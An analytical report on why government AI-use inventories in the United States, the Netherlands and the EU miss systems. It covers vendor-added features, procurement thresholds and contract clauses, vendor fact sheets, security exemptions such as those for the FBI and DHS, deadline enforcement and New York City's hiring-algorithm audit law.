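GSA noticed its chatbot and probably listed it. GAO studied nine purchases at civilian agencies and appears to have chosen all but one from public inventories. Its report is therefore good evidence that agencies can receive AI that nobody asked for, but poor evidence of how often they then fail to list it, because agencies had already found most of the systems GAO studied.

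An agency could look for forgotten AI in its contracts, but it would need a good overview of them. In the autumn of 2026, Van der Burg, speaking for the Dutch government, told MPs that the government had too little capacity to provide an overview of its IT contracts (Reijner, 2026, *Van der Burg*). MPs had a list of contracts that were about to expire, but the MP El Boujdaini said it was still unclear how much the government spent on technology from outside Europe, or what kinds of contracts these were.

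Ministries sometimes lack basic facts about the services they use. According to the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Het Rijk in de cloud* (2025), Dutch ministries reported 1,588 cloud services, and for 26 percent of them the type of cloud was unknown. A ministry that doesn't know what type of cloud a service uses is unlikely to know which of its features use AI. Still, the ministries could list these services without knowing much about them.

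### AI that arrives in an update

Employees in several of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied said vendors had added AI to products already under contract. Some vendors refused to let cities opt out of the new features. Others had built the features so deeply into software the cities needed that staff struggled to turn them off. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker.

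In all these cases somebody noticed the new feature, and interviews can't reveal features that nobody noticed. A speaker quoted in StateTech's *State and Local Security Leaders Share How They Handle Vendor AI Use* (2026) thought that without a disclosure requirement, governments don't know what AI their vendors are using "9 times out of 10." That figure is an impression rather than a measurement, but the speaker deals with the problem.

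AI features with well-known names are easier to spot. The 2025 US inventory lists 102 uses of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 of Anthropic's Claude, according to GovExec. Copilot works inside ordinary office software, but it is sold under its own brand and staff are likely to have heard of it. An unbranded ranking feature in a housing database is harder to notice, although it may matter more to residents.

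### Purchases too small to review

Many cities review only purchases above a certain price, and employees can make smaller ones with a city purchasing card. One procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that the thresholds use a project's dollar value to gauge its risk. This works reasonably well for furniture, but a free transcription tool can expose residents' private information as easily as an expensive one. In one city, an employee had used a free transcription tool that lacked a proper way to get consent for the data it collected.

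A city can also receive AI for free, as New Orleans did when the software company Palantir donated its predictive policing technology as a "philanthropic gift." A price threshold would not have covered that donation, even though predictive policing is one of the most sensitive kinds of AI a city can have. Cities can also "piggyback" on a contract that another government has negotiated, and they often don't renegotiate its terms.

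Johnson and colleagues concluded that most AI reaches city governments through routes other than a formal tender. They based this on interviews in seven mostly large cities, not on a count of purchases. Their conclusion also concerns the number of tools, not their importance. A city would normally hold a tender for a costly fraud detection system, so the purchases that escape review may include many chatbots but few systems that make decisions about residents.

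The cities differed in how much of their AI purchasing they could see. An IT leader in one said departments could make purchases below the threshold with little oversight, and the IT department often learned of them only afterward. Another city sent everything involving a company through central review, even donations. A third had built its AI review into its online system for all purchases, and an analyst there was "pretty confident" that it would catch any AI system. The review would still miss AI that a vendor added after the purchase.

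Auditors can also ask each department. The City of Fort Worth's *Artificial Intelligence Audit* (2026) surveyed the city's departments, and 18 of 27 reported using AI tools or software with AI built in. Such surveys can find free tools and new features that contracts don't mention, if the staff who answer recognize them as AI.

But annual surveys don't guarantee a complete inventory. New York City surveys its agencies every year, yet the state comptroller found in a 2026 follow-up to his earlier audit that the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools (City & State, 2026). The city's law covers only tools that materially affect the public, so agencies could comply fully and still leave out most of the office software they have bought.

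### Whose job is it to register?

Even when the buyer and builder both know that a product contains AI, each can leave registering it to the other. In 2026, the Dutch government's auditors found that five of ten organizations had no process for registering algorithms they bought, and two called this a blind spot, according to Gemeente.nu.

Even without a process, a conscientious employee may register the software, so entries aren't necessarily missing. But the auditors chose organizations that already had entries in the register, and the many public bodies with none are unlikely to be better at registering what they buy.

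A public body that buys commercial software has to register it itself, because private vendors can't publish in the Dutch register. It is less obvious who should register an algorithm that one public body builds for another. If a hundred municipalities use the same program, the supplier could write the technical description once, and each municipality could add what it uses the program for.

The American rule is clearer because OMB's definition of a use case includes AI that an agency procures. The Internal Revenue Service still left contracted tools out of its inventory, so a clear rule isn't enough if the staff who manage contracts don't know about it.

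It is harder to say who should list AI that a contractor uses on its own initiative. Vendors increasingly rely on AI to do the work they were hired for, according to Pitt Cyber's *Procuring Public Sector AI*. If a consulting firm drafts a report with a chatbot, the agency receives only the report and may never learn how the firm wrote it.

### What a contract can require

The simplest remedy is to make vendors tell the buyer which AI it is buying. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memo known as M-25-22, set the current US federal rules for buying AI in April 2025. It replaced a 2024 memo on the subject and accompanies M-25-21, a memo on using AI.

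Under M-25-22, agencies should work out early whether a system is likely to have high-impact uses. If so, they should require the vendor to supply enough information for an impact assessment. That information should help agencies answer the inventory's risk questions. Agencies must also be able to test and monitor the AI they buy.

The memo is weaker on updates. It tells agencies to "consider, where relevant," requiring vendors to notify them before adding new AI features. An agency can consider this, decide against it and still comply. The memo's table of required actions also has no step for telling whoever keeps the inventory about a purchase.

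The memo's scope is a bigger problem. It excludes AI embedded in common commercial products, such as a word processor that suggests text, if the product is widely available to the public and has substantial uses that don't involve AI. Agencies still have to report common uses of such products on OMB's separate form, even though the purchasing rules don't ask them to consider getting notice of the AI features. The memo also excludes AI that a contractor uses incidentally, although agencies must decide whether some contracts should require vendors to disclose it.

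M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and to older contracts that agencies extend on or after that date. Most of the purchased systems in the 2025 inventory therefore probably came from contracts that predate the rules, so that inventory can't show whether the rules work. The rules' effect should grow as agencies renew old contracts.

Agencies can't always get the contract terms they want. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities plan for natural disasters. It placed the order under an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. That limited the AI terms it could add, and FEMA couldn't require the vendor to test the system after the award. An agency that wanted notice of new features could face the same problem.

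It is also hard to find out how many federal contracts include a notification clause. GAO found that four large agencies, including GSA and the Defense Department, weren't systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, such as which contract terms had worked. All four agreed to start doing so.

Some American states have gone further. Georgia's chief information officer, Shawnzia Thomas, told StateTech that on "most days" the state's contracts require vendors to disclose whether and how they use AI. GovRAMP, a program that checks the security of cloud products for state and local governments, treats the addition of generative AI to a product as a significant change and notifies participating agencies. These notices are almost exactly what the keeper of an inventory needs, but they cover only generative AI. A feature that ranks housing complaints with older machine learning might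 not trigger one.

Amsterdam published standard clauses for buying algorithms in 2020. They separate the information a city needs to explain an algorithm to residents from the technical details it needs for an audit. The supplier can ask the city to keep those technical details confidential. Experts working with the European Commission built on Amsterdam's clauses to write the EU model clauses, first published in 2023. These have a full version for high-risk AI and a lighter one for other AI. Public bodies can choose whether to use them, and there seem to be no public figures on how many contracts include either set.

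Model clauses have not solved the registration problem in the Netherlands, where half of the audited organizations still had no process for bought algorithms six years after Amsterdam published its clauses. Buyers attach these clauses to contracts for AI, but the systems most likely to be missing from inventories are bought under contracts for something else. To catch those systems, every software contract would need a clause requiring notice of any AI the product includes now or adds later.

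### The GovAI fact sheet

American local governments have tried a standard questionnaire for vendors. San José's privacy staff had found vendors hesitant to share information about their products, and other agencies had the same complaint, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. About 50 agencies met in November 2023 to form the GovAI Coalition, which published the questionnaire, called the AI FactSheet, the following March. It has 23 open questions on topics such as the system's purpose, training data and performance.

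*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the GovAI Coalition has since grown to more than 600 public bodies, and that more than 300 have used the sheet. Vendors that join its registry pledge to complete the sheet and keep it up to date, so that agencies can be open with residents about the AI they use. If vendors kept that promise, a city could copy much of its inventory from their answers and learn about new features from their updates.

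Kuehnert and colleagues scored 39 completed sheets on a three-point scale. Vendors did best at explaining their product's purpose and limits, for which 16 sheets got the top score. They did much worse on training data, for which 22 sheets got the lowest score and seven the highest. One vendor wrote that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods," and another mentioned only "tens of thousands of images."

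Twenty-one sheets contained no performance results. Eighteen of these listed a measure, such as accuracy, without a number. Vendors who gave a figure often didn't describe the data behind it. One claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing," which a buyer can't check.

Part of the problem is that vendors have good reason to treat the sheets as advertising, because the coalition puts completed ones in a public registry where agencies can look for products. The coalition's review mostly checks whether a sheet is complete, not whether it is accurate, so a vendor can fill every box with praise for its product.

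### Does secrecy keep systems off the list?

Vendors' secrecy is a popular explanation for poor inventories, and vendors do withhold information. Cities told Johnson and colleagues that vendors often cited intellectual property when refusing to answer basic questions. Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that competitors could use public records law to obtain anything a vendor wrote to a government, and one described its methods as "our edge."

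But a buyer can list a system without knowing how it works. A basic entry needs only the name, vendor and purpose, and vendors are usually eager to explain the purpose. California's list of high-risk systems includes Turnitin's AI detector and Thomson Reuters' fraud detection, and neither company had to reveal its methods to be listed. So although secrecy is a good explanation for an empty training data field, it doesn't explain well why a system is missing from the inventory altogether.

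Vendor secrecy can keep a whole system out of an inventory only if the vendor conceals that the product contains AI, or doesn't mention it and nobody asks. The interviews suggest the second is common. Several city employees said vendors hadn't volunteered basic information about their AI, and staff in cities without AI standards often didn't know what to ask. This problem is closer to buyer ignorance than vendor secrecy. The most important questions for coverage are whether a product contains AI and whether the vendor will tell the buyer if that changes. A vendor can answer both without revealing anything a competitor could use.

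Some technical fields would stay empty even if vendors were completely open, because many vendors build their products on another company's general model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and don't know what data it was trained on. An inventory form could deal with this by asking which underlying model the product uses. Some of the people Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed suggested a standard list of common models for the fact sheet.

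Agencies may also know more than they publish. M-25-22 requires contracts to let an agency share a vendor's test results internally, but it doesn't require them to allow public disclosure. An agency could therefore have good test results on file while its public entry contains nothing about them.

Buyers have some power to insist on answers if they are prepared to refuse a purchase. One city required an AI review for every AI purchase. When a vendor told the city's IT director that basic information about the model's performance was proprietary, the director refused to buy the product. In other cities, the employees who reviewed AI had no power to stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

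## How much do security exemptions hide?

Vendors' secrecy seldom keeps a whole system out of an inventory, but governments' own secrecy can. Inventory rules allow for government secrecy in three ways: some bodies don't have to report their AI, some report a system to a central office that doesn't publish it, and some publish an entry but withhold details. The public can't tell a system that was exempt from reporting from one reported in confidence, but the difference matters to an auditor because only the confidential report leaves a record outside the agency.

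### Who owes no inventory

The US inventory requirement excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Other agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system, such as a system used for intelligence work.

The Defense Department leaves a very large gap in the government-wide AI inventory when measured by users, but a smaller one when measured by use cases. About 1.5 million of its 3.5 million employees were using commercial AI tools in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Much of that is probably everyday use of chatbots, which a civilian agency would report by certifying a few common uses on OMB's form. GAO's report on military AI gave a figure of 378 use cases, which would add about a tenth to the inventory's 3,611 entries. No comparable public figure seems to exist for the intelligence agencies.

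A public body that is exempt from reporting may still keep an inventory. The DoD Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) says the department was exempt but was maintaining an internal inventory "in line with requirements for other federal agencies." The exemption still reduces outside scrutiny. GAO left the Defense Department out of the inventory comparison in its 2025 review of generative AI because the department was exempt.

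Some exempt offices have very little AI to hide. The Drug Enforcement Administration's small intelligence office used one AI tool in 2024, which another intelligence agency had built to sort and summarize foreign news about drugs (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

### What other bodies may withhold

A US agency that has to report can keep a use case out of its public inventory if disclosure law permits. If only some details are sensitive, OMB requires the agency to publish the rest. The Department of Justice said in notes to its 2024 inventory that it applied the same standard as for freedom of information requests and preferred releasing part of an entry to withholding all of it.

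The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Minister en de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2025) explains that the Dutch guidance has a fourth category, D, for algorithms covered by an exception. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (2024) shows that the register's form offers only categories A to C, so an algorithm in category D leaves no public trace. The state secretary told parliament in the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025) that organizations keep internal records of such cases. The justice and asylum ministries have more than 40 organizations under them, so an auditor wanting a full list might have to ask each one.

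The EU AI Act is more restrictive. It doesn't apply to national security, and the version amended in July 2026, published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), keeps that exclusion. Under the article reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, high-risk AI for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control is registered in a secure section of the EU database that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can see. That section will cover some of the most sensitive systems governments use. A list by eu-LISA (2024), the agency that runs the EU's border and police databases, includes lie detectors, tools that assess how reliable evidence is, and software that predicts whether someone will reoffend.

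| Regime | No duty to report | Recorded but not published | Published in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Defense Department, intelligence agencies, national security systems | Uses that disclosure law protects, reported to OMB | Entries without the protected details |
| Netherlands | No statutory duty yet, so no formal exclusion | Exempt algorithms, in each organization's own records | Entries without details that could harm an investigation |
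| EU AI Act | National security | High-risk AI for policing, migration and borders | None, because the whole entry is closed |

American and Dutch officials decide case by case what to withhold, whereas the EU closes off whole areas of government. That seems broader than necessary, since by July 2025 the Dutch police had published six algorithms in the national register and the immigration service had published two. Entries in the EU's closed section also have fewer fields than public ones, and omit, for example, the instructions for use. Keeping methods from suspects doesn't explain why regulators should get less information too, although they may be able to request it separately.

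### The FBI's 50 entries

The FBI publishes inventory entries through the Justice Department, though it could arguably publish nothing. Its officials told the Justice Department's inspector general that the whole bureau belongs to the intelligence community, and OMB's rules exclude AI used "within the Intelligence Community." The FBI evidently doesn't read the exclusion that broadly.

The FBI listed 19 use cases for 2024 and 50 for 2025, according to FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* (2026). Law enforcement uses rose from 15 to 27, accounting for only 12 of the 31 additional entries. The list also includes tools that transcribe, summarize and redact documents.

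Nine of the law enforcement uses are high-impact, and the FBI has deployed all of them. They include facial recognition, biometric matching and automatic vehicle identification, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. Biometric Update pointed out that such tools can narrow a list of suspects or determine which leads investigators follow first. The FBI had not completed the required risk management steps for any of the nine.

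Many of the descriptions are too vague to be useful. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found one FBI tool whose output the bureau described only as "text." The FBI did not name the vendors of eight of the nine high-impact tools. The US Marshals Service, which is also part of the Justice Department, names Clearview AI, a company that collected billions of online images for its face recognition database. The service first reported the tool in 2024, according to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*. In its entry, the service says that a match is only an investigative lead, which officers must corroborate before acting. So a law enforcement agency can, at least in some cases, name a controversial vendor and explain how it uses the tool.

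The Justice Department acknowledges that it withheld some information from the 2025 inventory because of legal and policy restrictions. Because that notice is general, someone reading a vague FBI entry can't tell whether the bureau withheld the details or just wrote a poor description.

In August 2026 the FBI's chief AI officer, Katie Noyes, told a conference that the bureau had 139 approved AI use cases, almost three times as many as on its public list. An FBI spokesperson said that additional approvals would appear in the next annual inventory, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). This reporting delay could explain much of the difference, but only if the FBI approved uses much faster than in the previous year. The 139 may also include national security uses, which the public list can leave out. If the next inventory has about 139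 entries or more, the gap was probably mostly due to the delay. If it has far fewer and the FBI has retired few uses, the bureau is probably withholding a lot.

Even the FBI's internal list may have gaps. In 2024 the bureau began its first inventory to include national security uses. It asked staff about computer vision in March and about all other AI in August, then sent OMB's questionnaire to the people responsible for the systems staff had reported. But FBI officials told the inspector general that vendors may build AI into their products without disclosing it. Even officials with full access to classified information could therefore use AI without knowing it. The bureau can't be sure whether a product contains AI unless it gets a list of the software's components, which vendors rarely provide.

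### In use before the public knew

Mobile Fortify, the face-scanning app that immigration agents use, is the best-documented case of a system being used without being listed. DHS had prepared a preliminary privacy analysis by February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, and agents began using the app in May. The news outlet 404 Media revealed it in June, but the updated inventory DHS released that summer did not include it. In a November letter to the department's privacy officer, published by the privacy group EPIC (2025), civil society groups still had to describe the app as something ICE was "reportedly" using.

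FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that DHS listed the app in January 2026, about eight months after agents started using it. An exemption probably doesn't explain the delay, because DHS published the entry with no apparent change in the app's sensitivity. Under the annual cycle, an agency can use a new tool for months before having to list it.

The delay mattered because agents used the app on suspected undocumented immigrants and American protesters. The app draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

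The January 2026 inventory also listed ICE's real-time translation tool, but as not yet deployed. In July, DHS changed the status to deployed and gave a start date of June 2025, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The tool's existence was public for half of the time between that start date and the correction, but the inventory wrongly suggested that it wasn't yet affecting anyone.

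The FBI's dates are harder to interpret. Its three clearly labeled facial recognition entries all have 2025 deployment dates, although the press has reported for years that the FBI uses the technology. In August 2022 the bureau issued a policy on buying and tracking it, and in December 2023 it issued another on using it. The 2025 dates could be correct if they refer to new products or versions, but the entries don't show what the FBI was using before.

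### Would publication help suspects?

The Dutch government has explained why police might need an exception. In 2023 the MP Leijten proposed removing the planned law enforcement exception to the algorithm register. Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (2023) replied in *Brief van de Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* that publishing an algorithm developed for a specific investigation could make that investigation impossible, because criminals could learn the police's methods and tactics. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota uitzondering registratieplicht voor de rechtshandhaving* (2023), an internal note prepared for the minister, gave the example of models used in ongoing investigations.

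This argument is convincing for a model built to trace one criminal network, since even disclosing that the model exists could warn the suspects. It is much weaker for a tool that police use routinely, such as facial recognition. Suspects already know that police use it, so an entry saying so would hardly help them avoid it. The entry could also give error rates for different groups of people without revealing which cameras the police use or whom they are looking for.

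The need for secrecy can also end when the investigation does. During negotiations on the EU AI Act, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (2022) told parliament that the Dutch government wanted the exception limited to necessary cases and in time. The EU's closed section covers both routine and temporary tools, and the article sets no date for making an entry public.

The main argument against secrecy is that the exempted systems can do the most harm. A mistaken face match can get someone detained, and people can't easily challenge a system they don't know about. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* warns that unreliable tools can expose people to unfair scrutiny, detention and travel restrictions. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* argues that making investigative techniques state secrets increases impunity.

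Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, also found evidence that police had lobbied for the EU exception. In a document it obtained, an informal group of senior police officers took credit for "important changes" in governments' position on the AI Act, including one on the mandatory publication of police AI. This suggests that police, who had the most to gain from secrecy, helped decide how much the law would allow. However, lobbyists often exaggerate their influence, and police may have had good reasons for wanting the exception.

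### How much of the shortfall is secrecy?

According to figures GAO collected for 2022, US agencies did not clear 28 percent of their AI use cases for release. This is a rough upper limit on the overall share they withheld, because agencies may have just skipped the question for some use cases. The share can be much higher at individual agencies. In 2025, the IRS kept just over half of its use cases out of public view, including some exempt research.

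These figures cover only uses that agencies reported or recorded internally. The Justice Department's inventory grew from 15 entries in 2023 to 241 in 2024, while the rules still exempted national security systems and let agencies withhold sensitive uses. Some of the new entries described new AI, but secrecy can't have kept most of the older systems off the 2023 list if the department could publish them a year later. A more thorough search is a better explanation, since all 42 of the department's components answered its request for information in 2024.

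The exemptions don't hide all law enforcement uses of AI, and agencies publish many of them. Law enforcement was the most common use in DHS's 2025 inventory, Nextgov reported, and made up about 62 percent of the Justice Department's deployed uses, according to MeriTalk.

In the Netherlands, the benefits agency had no algorithms in category D in June 2025, so none of its backlog was due to secrecy. Customs could plausibly have claimed an exception for algorithms that help it catch smugglers, but it published every impactful algorithm it had identified.

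The Dutch police are a more likely case of secrecy. They reported using 23 AI systems in 2024, but the register had six police entries in July 2025, so at least 17 systems were missing. Some may have been exempt, while others may have been ordinary software that the police didn't have to register. The ministry didn't say how many were exempt, so outsiders can't tell the two groups apart.

Security exemptions can't explain the gaps at ordinary civilian agencies such as the Small Business Administration, which had searched only one office for AI uses. Agencies with real secrets have similar recordkeeping problems. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2026) found incomplete and outdated records of ordinary computer systems at three parts of the Justice Department, including the Marshals Service. Most of the errors were minor, and the office blamed inconsistent recordkeeping.

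Exemptions also explain few of the missing risk answers in published entries. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which mostly provides health care and benefits, accounts for nearly half of all high-impact uses. ICE's entry for its license plate reader originally listed the safeguards as "in-progress," which means ICE had not finished the work, not that it was keeping the results secret.

### Counts, auditors and legislators

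Publishing a count is the simplest way for a government to disclose something about its secret AI without describing it. In 2024 OMB told agencies to publish totals for the uses they withheld, and the Defense Department was supposed to do the same. That December, FedScoop reported that it was still unclear when the totals would come out. The Defense Department's statement on its compliance gave no totals.

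The 2025 guidance dropped the general requirement. Agencies now have to count only the withheld uses for which they have waived at least one safeguard, and give the number of safeguards waived for each. An agency that withholds 40 uses and has waivers for three would publish a count of three and nothing about the other 37.

A full count would be more useful, and there is little sign that publishing it would be dangerous. GAO has published totals for the Defense Department's AI uses and for those the IRS withheld, without describing the sensitive systems. A count would show how many systems the exemptions hide, though not whether an agency was right to withhold them. An unexpected rise would also give legislators a reason to ask questions.

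Auditors can check the decisions themselves if they get the complete list. The best evidence is that the DHS inspector general found the 66 uses missing from the public list. Auditors can catch later omissions only if DHS keeps giving them access.

Publishing part of an entry can also answer specific questions. The Mobile Fortify entry named NEC as the vendor, which Biometric Update said had been an open question since the first press reports. Lawmakers had asked whether ICE tested the app before using it, and MeriTalk reported that the inventory stated ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate the AI models" behind it. The January entry also showed that ICE had no process for people to appeal a result. None of this obviously helps someone evade the app, but it gives lawyers and legislators something specific to challenge.

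Reporting to legislators has a weaker record. Congress gave intelligence agencies until June 21, 2023, to report on their work to develop and adopt AI. Neither the FBI nor the Drug Enforcement Administration's intelligence office had submitted its report by September 2024, 15 months after the deadline. Their exemption from the public inventory did not excuse the delay, because Congress imposed this requirement specifically on intelligence agencies.

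## Would penalties fill the gaps?

Neither the American nor the Dutch government fines its agencies for leaving an AI system off the list. The best available test of whether fines would help comes from the private sector. New York City can fine employers that use hiring algorithms without publishing an audit of them, but few employers have published one. The city's experience suggests that fines do little if nobody can tell which employers should be paying them.

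### Who can act against a US agency?

OMB comes closest to being an enforcer. Under Vought's M-25-21 memo, it can hold "periodic accountability reviews" of how agencies control the risks of high-impact AI. It also prepares the president's budget, which gives it general leverage over agencies. But the memo doesn't tie funding to the inventory or name any other consequence for failing to file one. It relies heavily on agencies to supervise themselves, requiring each to publish a plan for complying with the memo and a new one every two years until 2036.

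An agency that misses the deadline can publish late. The General Services Administration did not post its 2025 inventory when other agencies did, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The agency has since published one, but it doesn't classify AI uses by risk.

GAO can't order agencies to fix the failures it finds. Of the 19 agencies that received its 35 recommendations in 2023, ten agreed with theirs and only the White House science office rejected its recommendation outright, although OMB disputed one of its two. The departments of Agriculture, Commerce, Energy and the Interior all agreed to correct their inventories and gave target dates between September and December 2024. By July 2025, GAO had not recorded any of its inventory recommendations as carried out. GAO takes time to check such work, so some departments may have finished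 before GAO recorded it. Still, an agency could agree with GAO, miss its own target date and face no consequence beyond a recommendation marked "open" on GAO's website.

### The rule that unsafe AI must stop

The toughest sanction in federal AI policy is that an agency must safely stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply with minimum safeguards. M-25-21 gave agencies 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to implement and document these safeguards, which include testing and appeals. Losing the AI could hurt an agency more than a fine, because it would pay a fine with public money but would have to do its work without the tool.

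An agency has three ways to keep using a tool that lacks some safeguards. It can run the tool as a pilot of limited scale and duration, if its Chief AI Officer certifies the pilot. The officer can also waive a safeguard that would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." Finally, the agency can decide that the use isn't high-impact. If the memo presumes that kind of use to be high-impact, an official has to explain the decision to the Chief AI Officer in writing, but OMB sees the explanation only if it asks.

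The Chief AI Officer therefore has a lot of power over whether the rule applies. But the officer works for the agency that would lose the tool, and part of the job is promoting the use of AI. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary, but the memo doesn't require OMB's approval.

DHS has since given its Chief AI Officer even more discretion. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the officer waive any requirement in the department's AI policy, including its bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that these waivers need no independent review, notice to Congress or the public, or end date. The directive does require waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide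 policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply to the high-impact safeguards. Those conditions offer less protection where DHS's policy is stricter than OMB's, as with its ban on using AI for improper large-scale surveillance.

### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the deadline and compared their answers with their inventories. The table shows some of the results.

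| Agency | What it did |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the nine risk fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Reported full compliance and said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot, but gave no information about appeals for its two other high-impact uses |
| NASA | Removed uses that fell short, but had not completed an independent review of its one high-impact use |
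| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact, and had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Posted no updated inventory |

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is the best evidence that the threat worked. GAO asked the department in December 2023 to fix its inventory, and that recommendation was still open in September 2025. VA then completed the risk fields for 90 tools around a deadline it had to meet or risk losing them. The comparison is imperfect because GAO had asked for more basic information, and a completed field can still be uninformative. But it shows that the department could do a lot of paperwork when it had a strong reason to.

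The two uses that the Energy Department reclassified were versions of Microsoft's Copilot at a national laboratory. Office software like this is rarely a principal basis for decisions about people's rights, so the new label is probably right. But an agency with a riskier tool could also escape the rule by reclassifying it.

Agencies hardly used waivers. FedScoop found one at the Los Alamos laboratory, for a document search tool that the Energy Department hadn't labeled high-impact. This could mean that agencies rarely needed waivers, or that they didn't expect anyone to check whether they had stopped using noncompliant tools. The Environmental Protection Agency's inventory supports the second explanation, because it listed a deployed high-impact use that didn't yet meet all the requirements.

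DHS and the Justice Department, whose tools include face recognition, were among the agencies that posted nothing. DHS had been partly shut down for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that the shutdown was no excuse, because agencies had known about the deadline for a year. DHS published an update in June that listed its face-scanning app, Mobile Fortify, as still in use.

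The deadline led some agencies to fill in more inventory fields and took a few tools out of use. It probably did not lead agencies to list more of their systems. The rule also applies to unlisted high-impact AI, but hardly anyone outside the agency would know that such a system should be stopped. An official who fears losing a tool therefore has a reason not to list it.

### The Dutch preference for audits

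The Dutch government considered making registration compulsory in 2025 but decided against it for the time being. MPs raised the idea in a January debate. The next month, the data protection authority warned that registration was moving too slowly to give an adequate view of the riskier uses. In a letter of August 21, the Dutch Ministry of the Interior (2025) wrote that it was still exploring compulsory registration. In a second letter, on September 9, the Dutch Ministry of the Interior (2025) concluded that a statutory duty was not yet appropriate.

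The state secretary, Van Marum, agreed that complete and accurate registration depends on solid supervision, but wanted to achieve it through audits. The ministry would turn the Algoritmekader, the government's guidance on algorithms, into a standard that an independent IT auditor could test an organization against. The organization's leaders would have to account for the auditor's verdict to elected representatives, such as a municipal council. That would help the data protection authority, which coordinates the supervision of risky algorithms. Van Marum also expected planned rules on algorithmic decisions to make registration more urgent.

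This plan has one clear advantage over a fine because it pays someone to look for missing entries. But it depended on a standard that didn't exist yet, which was to be based on a document that most of the organizations the government's auditors studied in 2026 had hardly known about. The auditors' study of the register, which Van Marum had requested, started from algorithms already in it, so it couldn't show how many were missing.

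Van Marum said "not yet" to a duty, which left room for one later, and it is unclear whether the government's position has changed. The auditors' findings strengthen the case for a duty. Even without fines, a duty could help if it required every public body to answer, including the 148 municipalities without entries.

### A law with fines

New York City's Local Law 144 has been in force since July 2023. It applies to employers that use certain automated tools to screen job candidates or choose people for promotion. An independent auditor must test each tool for bias every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

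The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Local Law 144 doesn't prohibit low ratios, but employers have to publish them.

An employer that breaks the law can be fined $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. At the top rate, a year-long violation would cost $547,500. The total could be higher, because the law is unclear on whether violations are counted per tool, per job posting or per applicant.

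For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes looking for these documents on each of 391 employers' websites in the autumn of 2023. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Even among the 267 employers with openings in New York, only 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses. The law was also only a few months old. *Null Compliance* found 19 audit reports a month after the law took effect, including some from software vendors. Gerchick (2025) found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by early November 2024. The number probably grew, but 44 is still very few for a city with as many employers as New York.

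### Why a missing notice didn't prove a violation

The study doesn't show that about 95 percent of the employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment. City rules interpret this narrowly to mean that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones.

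Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties. The law applies to an employer that gives a résumé score 60 percent of the weight and a recruiter's opinion 40 percent, but not to one that reverses the weights and never lets the score overrule the recruiter. Neither job seekers nor researchers can see the weights.

An employer with no audit on its website might not use a hiring algorithm, might use one that falls outside the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. A missing notice proves even less, because employers may send notices by email or post. The researchers called this situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Public inventories have the same problem when a body lists nothing and nobody knows what it uses.

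Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some may well have been right. Another employer had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. The law may have changed that employer's behavior, but a count of published audits would not show this.

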